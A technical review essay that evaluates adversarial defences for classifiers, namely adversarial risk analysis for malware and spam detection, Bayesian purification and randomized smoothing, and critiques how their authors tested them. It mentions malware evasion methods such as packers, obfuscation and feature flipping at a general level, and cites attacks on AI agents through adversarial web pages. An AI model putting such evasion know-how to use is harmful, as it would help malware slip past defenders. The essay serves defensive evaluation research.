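But this also means that AB-ACRA, as tested, ignores the file's other 64 features. Changing one of those doesn't affect the label, whether or not the defender has modelled attackers correctly. Multinomial regression trained on only the 12 features would have the same immunity, so testing it would have shown how much of the 0.66 came from discarding features. The attacker probably prefers to change the 12 anyway, since they have the largest weights, so I don't expect discarding the others to explain the whole improvement.

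### An attacker the defender already knows

Gallego and colleagues gave the attacker a utility of 0.7 for getting any type of malware labelled harmless, and modelled the defender's uncertainty about that utility with a beta distribution centred on 0.7. Neither choice affects the result, because there is only one harmless class and the attacker faces no penalty for alterations. The only unknown that matters in the test is therefore the attacker's belief about the classifier, and the defender's distribution for that belief is centred on its true value.

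Its variance corresponds to $k=0.1$ in the spam tests, and the independent draws again make some useless changes look worthwhile. If a simulated attacker thinks an unaltered file has a 30% chance of passing, the highest of its draws for 76 changes that make no difference will typically be nearly 50%. Many simulated attackers therefore use their one change on a useless feature, which the real attacker in the test doesn't do. AB-ACRA did well despite this mismatch, which is mildly encouraging.

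The spam tests also added noise to the spammer's beliefs, but the malware tests had no equivalent. AB-ACRA was tested only against the one-feature attack, although the unprotected classifier had lost another 11 points by the fourth alteration. AB-ACRA was not scored on unaltered files either, so it is unknown, as in the spam tests, how much it reduces performance when no attack occurs.

### Would the altered file still run?

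The simulated attacker switches 0s and 1s in a row of numbers that represents a program's features, but never builds the modified program. A real malware author needs the program to still work after the change, whereas a spammer can add a word to a message and send it.

Some of these changes are easy to make in a real file. A malware author can list an imported function that the program never calls, or insert an instruction in code that never runs. Changing a feature from 1 to 0 is harder. To remove an import, the author has to do without the function or have the program find it while running. To remove a common register, the author might have to rewrite most of the code. The simulated attacker can make all these changes equally easily, so some of the files used to obtain the 0.52 figure may not correspond to working malware.

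Real attackers also have options that the simulation leaves out. An inserted instruction usually includes a register name, so one edit can change two features. A packer, which compresses or encrypts a program and restores it when it runs, can hide most of the original code and imports at once. A defender who expects only one altered feature has no reason to consider the true original of a packed file. Leaving out these options makes the simulation too strict on the attacker, but it is too generous in another respect, and it is hard to say which matters more.

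Redondo and Ríos Insua (2020), in *Protecting From Malware Obfuscation Attacks Through Adversarial Risk Analysis*, tested something closer to a real attack. They ran malware through an open-source metamorphic tool, which rewrites a program's code without changing its behavior, and then extracted features from the resulting files. The accuracy of naive Bayes dropped by about 31%. Three or four simulated changes reduced the accuracy of multinomial regression by roughly as much, though the classifiers differ.

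Redondo and Ríos Insua then built AROA, a defence based on adversarial risk analysis, which did better than naive Bayes on the obfuscated malware. They show the improvement only in charts, without giving numbers, so its size can't be compared with AB-ACRA's 14 points. Unlike the AB-ACRA experiment, though, their study isn't open to the objection that the altered files might not work.

A defender could combine the two approaches by running known malware through several obfuscation tools, instead of flipping features, and recording how the 76 features change. The attacker's decision would then be which tool to use, if any. This would replace the one-change limit with alterations known to keep the programs working, but it would miss tools the defender doesn't have.

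### Comparisons with other defences

No one tested a game-theoretic classifier on the AB-ACRA malware data, and Redondo and Ríos Insua didn't test one on theirs. The thesis by Naveiro Flores says that ACRA proved more robust than its game-theoretic counterpart, but that comparison used only spam. Readers could miss this because the claim comes soon after the thesis cites the spam and malware case studies together as evidence for the method.

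The game-theoretic counterpart could easily have been added by setting the variance of the defender's distributions to zero. It would probably have matched or beaten AB-ACRA, because the attacker's beliefs were exactly what the defender expected. A useful comparison would also need attackers who depart from those expectations. *Large Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* uses game theory to test a malware detector on different data. It models the contest between attacker and detector as a Stackelberg game and simulates evasion attacks on real files.

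As in the spam tests, the lack of a comparison with adversarial training is a more serious omission. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) finds that, for Android malware, adversarial training works better with few, mostly informative features, provided that the model and the attacks suit each other. By the standards of malware detection, 76 features is few, so the conditions that made AB-ACRA practical may also have favoured adversarial training, its main rival.

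## Inferring the original as a Bayesian form of purification

AB-ACRA draws possible originals by trial and error, which takes too long for inputs with many features, such as images. Arce and colleagues put the same idea into a general framework that also allows for uncertainty about the classifier itself. During operation, they replace the random draws with a weighted sum over training examples. On handwritten digits, this defence kept most of its accuracy under an attack that left an unprotected network with very little. But its probabilities were badly overconfident, and it took over a thousand times as long to label an image. The attacker also may not have known about the defence.

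### The attacker as a channel

An adversarial channel $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ gives the probability of each observed instance $x'$ given the original $x$. This probability depends on the classifier's parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, because an attacker who knows the classifier can tailor the alteration to it.

ACRA's attack probabilities also form a channel, which the defender derives from the attacker's gains and beliefs. In the new framework the defender specifies the channel directly. The simplest choice adds random noise to every pixel. A more realistic one takes a known attack algorithm and adds noise to its output:

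$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The gradient $g$ is the direction of change that increases the network's error fastest, $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack and $\eta$ is the noise. The defender can also mix several attacks, assigning a probability to each and to no attack, or train a second network to generate attacks.

The classifier in this framework is a Bayesian neural network. It learns a probability distribution over its weights, $p(\theta\mid D)$, from the clean training data $D$, whereas ordinary training finds one value for each weight. In practice, the defender draws a few complete sets of weights from this distribution and averages their predictions.

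The defender is therefore uncertain about both the original and the weights, and integrates over both. For known weights, the probability of label $y$ together with observed instance $x'$ is

$$p(y,x'\mid\theta)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(x'\mid x,\theta)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Averaging this over $p(\theta\mid D)$, and dividing by the average probability of receiving $x'$ with any label, gives the prediction:

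$$p(y\mid x',D)=\frac{\mathbb E_{\theta\mid D}\big[p(y,x'\mid\theta)\big]}{\mathbb E_{\theta\mid D}\big[p(x'\mid\theta)\big]}$$

Like AB-ACRA's averaging rule, this formula assumes that the attack doesn't depend on the label, so in the two-word spam example it also gives 81% instead of the correct 87%. The assumption does little harm with handwritten digits, because the attacker alters every image and a clean image usually leaves little doubt about its digit.

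A defender facing an integrity attack could correct the formula by using a separate channel for each class and counting each training example towards its own label. The result would be the ACRA sum, with training examples in place of a model of the original inputs.

### Online and offline weights

Learning a good model of $p(x)$ is difficult for images. Arce and colleagues avoid it by treating the $N$ clean training inputs as the only possible originals, all equally likely in advance. With $S$ sets of weights, let $c_{si}=p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s)$ be the likelihood that an attacker facing weights $\theta_s$ would turn training input $x_i$ into $x'$. The integrals become sums, and the exact formula turns into what they call the online defence:

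$$p_{\text{ON}}(y\mid x')\approx\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_{si}}{\sum_{r}\sum_{k}c_{rk}}\;p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s)$$

The offline defence normalises the likelihoods separately for each set of weights, then averages over the sets equally:

$$p_{\text{OFF}}(y\mid x')\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_{si}}{\sum_{k}c_{sk}}\;p(y\mid x_i,\theta_s)$$

Take a made-up case with two sets of weights, A and B, and two training images, one of a 3 and one of an 8:

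| Weights | Possible original | Likelihood $c_{si}$ | Network's probability of "3" | Offline weight | Online weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the 3 | 0.080 | 95% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| A | the 8 | 0.020 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B | the 3 | 0.001 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B | the 8 | 0.009 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The offline defence gives a 46% probability that the image shows a 3, and the online defence gives 72%. The likelihoods under A add up to ten times those under B, so the online defence counts A's prediction ten times as heavily as B's. The offline defence assumes that the sum of the likelihoods is roughly the same for all plausible weights, in which case the received image doesn't help determine which weights are right.

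Both versions also assume that training images can stand in for the true original, which is rarely one of them. The result is closer to a vote among similar training images than to a reconstruction of the original.

Arce and colleagues regard the offline version as less faithful to the Bayesian model. That is correct if the channel depends on $\theta$, but such a channel assumes an odd attacker, because the received image can carry information about the right weights only if the attacker tailored it to those weights. The attacker they have in mind may have access to the defender's distribution over weights but knows no more about the right weights than the defender does. If the attacker instead targets the averaged prediction, the likelihoods $c_{si}$ are the same for every $s$, and the two formulas agree.

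### Restoring a single original

In Bayesian terms, purification methods usually replace the distribution $p(x\mid x')$ with a single restored input $\hat x$, then classify $\hat x$ as though it were certainly the original.

Restoring the most probable original can give a different label from averaging over all possible originals. Suppose a smudged digit has three possible originals: a 4 with probability 40%, and two different 9s with probabilities 35% and 25%. A purifier that restores the most probable original returns the label 4, but averaging gives a 60% probability that the digit is a 9.

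Some purifiers make the connection explicit. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, define the restored image as the most probable original, found by balancing two terms:

$$\hat x=\arg\max_x\big[\log p(x'\mid x)+\lambda\log p(x)\big]$$

The first term is a channel, and the second comes from a model of clean images, with $\lambda$ setting the second term's influence. Their simplest channel is Gaussian noise. They also combine their method with a channel learned from generated attacks, which they proposed in 2025. This combination is close to what Arce and colleagues do, except that it ends with one restored image. It has the same weakness, since the learned channel depends on which attacks the defender generated.

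Most current purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images step by step, and don't model the attacker. DiffPure (2022), a well-known example, adds noise to the received image and then runs the model to remove it, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear with the noise. *NADD* (2026) explains that adding more noise makes altered and clean images harder to tell apart, but also makes the model more likely to restore an image of the wrong class.

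*NAPPure* (2025) criticises standard purifiers for ignoring how the attacker produced the image, and shows that they in effect handle only additive changes. A defender who expects other kinds of change needs a different channel, which enters the Bayesian framework as the likelihood.

Purification can also use several candidates for the original. *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification* (2023) generates several restored versions of an input, classifies some of them and combines the outputs using a special product of the classifier's scores. A Bayesian defender would instead average the outputs, weighting each by the probability that its restored version is the original.

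Arce and colleagues don't compare their defences with a purifier that keeps a single image, so their tests can't show how much the defender gains by averaging over possible originals.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in 2019, adds random noise to the received input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Arce and colleagues derive it from their framework in three steps. They fix the network's weights, treat every conceivable image as an equally likely original, and take Gaussian noise as the channel. A Gaussian density depends only on the distance between $x$ and $x'$, so with a flat prior the distribution of originals is the same bell curve centred on the received image:

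$$p(x\mid x')=N(x;\,x',\sigma^2 I),\qquad p(y\mid x')\approx\mathbb E_{x\sim N(x',\sigma^2 I)}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]$$

If the classifier returns only a label for each copy, this average is the share of votes for each label.

This is a very crude description of an attacker. The flat prior treats television static and a neatly written digit as equally likely originals, and the channel models an attacker who changes pixels at random. The malware tests included a discrete counterpart of this defence, which treated all files one change away as equally likely and did no better than no defence.

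However, randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that the Bayesian derivation doesn't explain. If the most common label has probability $p_A > 1/2$ under the noise, no attacker can change it by moving the input less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, this distance is 0.64. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence, and the noise doesn't have to resemble a real attack. The online and offline defences have no such guarantee.

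### Results on handwritten digits

Arce and colleagues tested their defences on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attacker could change each image as long as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes was at most 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker could turn four black pixels white, or change all 784 pixels by about 0.07 each.

The one-step attack follows the gradient once. The stronger attack takes 50 smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and staying within the limit. These are the accuracies, averaged over three test sets:

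| Defence | Clean | One step | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| standard adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| training on a mixture of attacks | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| online | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| offline | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The 50-step attack cuts the undefended network's accuracy from 96% to 6%, but the online defence loses only 8 points. It also beats the best training-time variant under that attack by 11 points. But training on a mixture of attacks does better than the online defence on clean images, against the one-step attack, and against the other two attacks in the study. One of those two is designed to make the network uncertain, and the other alternates between causing errors and causing uncertainty.

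Without an attack, the online defence makes nearly three times as many errors as the undefended network. A defender can weigh this loss because this study, unlike the spam and malware studies, tests the defence on clean inputs. If attackers alter a share $a$ of the images with the 50-step attack, the online defence has an accuracy of $0.89-0.08a$ and the undefended network $0.96-0.90a$, so the defence is more accurate once $a$ is above about 9%. It is more accurate than mixture training only if $a$ is above about 42%.

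### Did the attacker know about the defence?

These comparisons depend on which system the attacker targeted. An attacker who computes gradients through the bare network finds changes that make it misclassify the received image, but the online defence uses the network to classify training images instead, and the received image only determines their weights. An attacker who knows this would try to change the weights.

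Arce and colleagues describe their attacks as "white-box", meaning that the attacker has complete knowledge of the model. They don't specify in the paper or its supplement whether the model includes the operation-time defence. In another paper from the same year, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) define a white-box attacker as one who knows the predictive model, its prior and its posterior, which also leaves this unclear.

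The running times suggest that the attacks targeted the bare network. Labelling one digit with the online defence takes 2.47 seconds, so 50 attack steps through the defence would take at least two minutes per image. For the 10,000 images in the standard MNIST test set, one attack at one strength would take two weeks. Processing images in batches or using fewer of them could have made attacking the defence feasible, so this evidence is only circumstantial.

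If the attacks did ignore the defence, 0.81 is the accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about it, and accuracy could be far lower against one who does. The comparison with 0.70 would also be unfair, because a network trained on attacks has no extra processing step for an attack to ignore.

Even with gradients computed through the online defence, an attack might have failed. If one training image has nearly all the weight, small pixel changes barely affect the output, so the gradient is of little use to the attacker. A simple alternative would be to move the received image towards a training image of another digit until most of the weight shifts to that image. The study doesn't report such an attack.

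The history of purification gives good reason for caution. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that defences often look more robust than they are when nobody tests them with tailored attacks. Diffusion purifiers are particularly hard to test because gradients must be computed back through many denoising steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the method behind DiffPure's original results, which depended on the accuracy of a numerical solver. Wesego and Rooshenas report that later attacks using smooth, large-scale changes could make standard diffusion purifiers collapse.

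Results from November 2026 show how large the difference can be. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers on web-shop pages shown to AI agents, first with an attacker who didn't know the defence and then with one who did:

| Defence | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG-60 (image compression) | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| GN-16 (added noise) | 39.6% | 12.1% |
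| SSNI | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The last two rows cover only 20 pages, so their figures are rough. These tasks have little in common with classifying digits, so the figures don't predict how far 0.81 would fall. They do show that a score against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense is a poor guide to the score against one who does.

Researchers on purification now often report the two cases separately. *PurSAMERE* (2026), for example, separates attacks on the classifier alone from attacks that approximate gradients through the purifier. Under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it averages 66.23% accuracy across three ways of limiting the attacker's changes. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts an image to restore the normal relationships between its patches, and reports the best results so far on four image collections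 under attacks adapted to the defence. The Bayesian defences need the same kind of test before anyone can compare them with these methods.

### Overconfident probabilities

A defender who assigns different utilities to different errors needs reliable probabilities as well as correct labels. Arce and colleagues evaluate the probabilities with the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the true label. Lower values are better, and a large penalty means that the defence gave a high probability to a wrong label.

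| Defence | Clean | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| training on a mixture of attacks | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| online | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| offline | 10.18 | 10.71 |

Assigning each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, regardless of the image, would score $\ln 10$, or 2.30. Both operation-time defences score worse than that even on clean images, although they label almost nine out of ten correctly.

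Arce and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to oversmoothing, which blurs the differences between digits. The scores are evidence against this explanation, because oversmoothing would make predictions vague, and vague predictions don't get a penalty of 10. The offline defence mislabels only 13% of clean images, so its average penalty on those errors must be above 60, which means it typically gave the true digit a probability below $10^{-26}$.

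A more likely cause is that one training image receives almost all the weight. Suppose the channel adds noise with $\sigma=0.1$, and the two nearest training images lie at distances of 7.0 and 7.1 from the received image. The likelihoods depend on squared distance, so the nearer image gets about $10^{30}$ times as much weight. If it shows the wrong digit, the classifier predicts that digit with near certainty. A channel with more noise would spread the weight over more images, but could cause real oversmoothing.

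The gap between the online and offline scores is also suspicious. Let $\hat p_s$ be the probability that the defence gives the true label using only the weights $\theta_s$. The online defence takes a weighted average of the $\hat p_s$, which can't exceed the largest of them, and the offline defence takes a plain average, which is at least $1/S$ of the largest. So

$$p_{\text{OFF}}\;\ge\;\frac1S\max_s\hat p_s\;\ge\;\frac1S\,p_{\text{ON}}$$

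and the offline penalty can exceed the online one by at most $\ln S$. With the five sets of weights that Arce and colleagues give as their default, this limit is 1.6, but the gap on clean images is 6.7. To produce such a gap with the same channel and inputs, the formulas would need over 800 sets of weights. The two implementations probably differed in some other way, so the scores can't show how much the online reweighting improves the probabilities.

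In another test, Arce and colleagues mixed digits with pictures of clothing and kept the half of the images that each classifier was most certain about. The attacker tried to make the classifier uncertain about digits and confident that clothing was digits. At every attack strength, mixture training was more accurate on the retained images than either operation-time defence. This measure matters more than plain accuracy to a defender who wants to pass doubtful cases to a person.

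### Predicting numbers

The framework also covers regression. Arce and colleagues tested it on wine quality scores, the energy needs of buildings and Californian house prices, using the same attack size of 2. The table gives the typical prediction error (the root mean squared error) on clean inputs and under the 50-step attack:

| Defence | Wine | Energy | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 → 15.19 | 2.32 → 8.55 | 0.20 → 0.43 |
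| training on a mixture of attacks | 0.74 → 1.09 | 2.27 → 2.93 | 0.23 → 0.52 |
| online | 1.11 → 1.11 | 2.96 → 3.19 | 0.44 → 0.44 |
| offline | 1.13 → 1.15 | 2.85 → 2.98 | 0.43 → 0.45 |

The operation-time defences are very stable, but stability alone is easy to achieve, because an attacker can't influence a prediction that ignores the input. Wine scores have a standard deviation below 0.9 on their original scale and of 1 after the usual standardisation. On either scale, predicting the average score for every wine would give a smaller error than the online defence does, with or without an attack.

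On the housing data, the online defence more than doubles the error on clean inputs and does no better than the undefended network under the 50-step attack. It helps only against the attack that alternates between causing errors and causing uncertainty, where it lowers the error from 0.76 to 0.45. Its results are best on the energy data, where it raises the error by about a quarter on clean inputs and cuts it by more than half under attack.

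The online defence's probabilities were reasonable for wine, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.25 on clean data compared with 1.16 for the undefended network. They were poor for energy, at 6.09 compared with 0.64. The offline defence scored 6.69 on wine and 30.52 on energy.

### Why the authors prefer training-time defence

The online defence has to compare every received input with many training inputs under several sets of weights. Even with 100 training inputs and five sets of weights, labelling a digit takes 2,470 milliseconds instead of 1.6. For the regression data, which have far fewer features, a prediction takes about five times as long as usual. The defender also has to keep the training inputs in memory. If the accuracy tests used the same settings, each prediction used about ten training images per digit, which could explain much of the loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

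The weights also require the channel's likelihood, $p(x'\mid x_i,\theta_s)$, which is easy to compute for added noise. However, many realistic attacks are long optimisation procedures that the defender can run but can't write as a formula. The defender then needs a likelihood-free method such as approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which rarely finds a simulated input that matches the observed one when there are many features.

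Training-time defence avoids both problems, because the defender only has to simulate attacks, and only during training. In their June 2026 revision, Arce and colleagues report that mixture training with 50 simulated attacks per example reached 0.99 on clean digits and 0.83 under the 50-step attack, with a standard deviation of 0.14 under attack. On average, mixture training matched the online defence's 0.81 under attack without the loss on clean images. Their new tests on colour photographs cover only training-time defences. They suggest neural posterior estimation as a faster way to infer originals during operation, but leave its development to later work.
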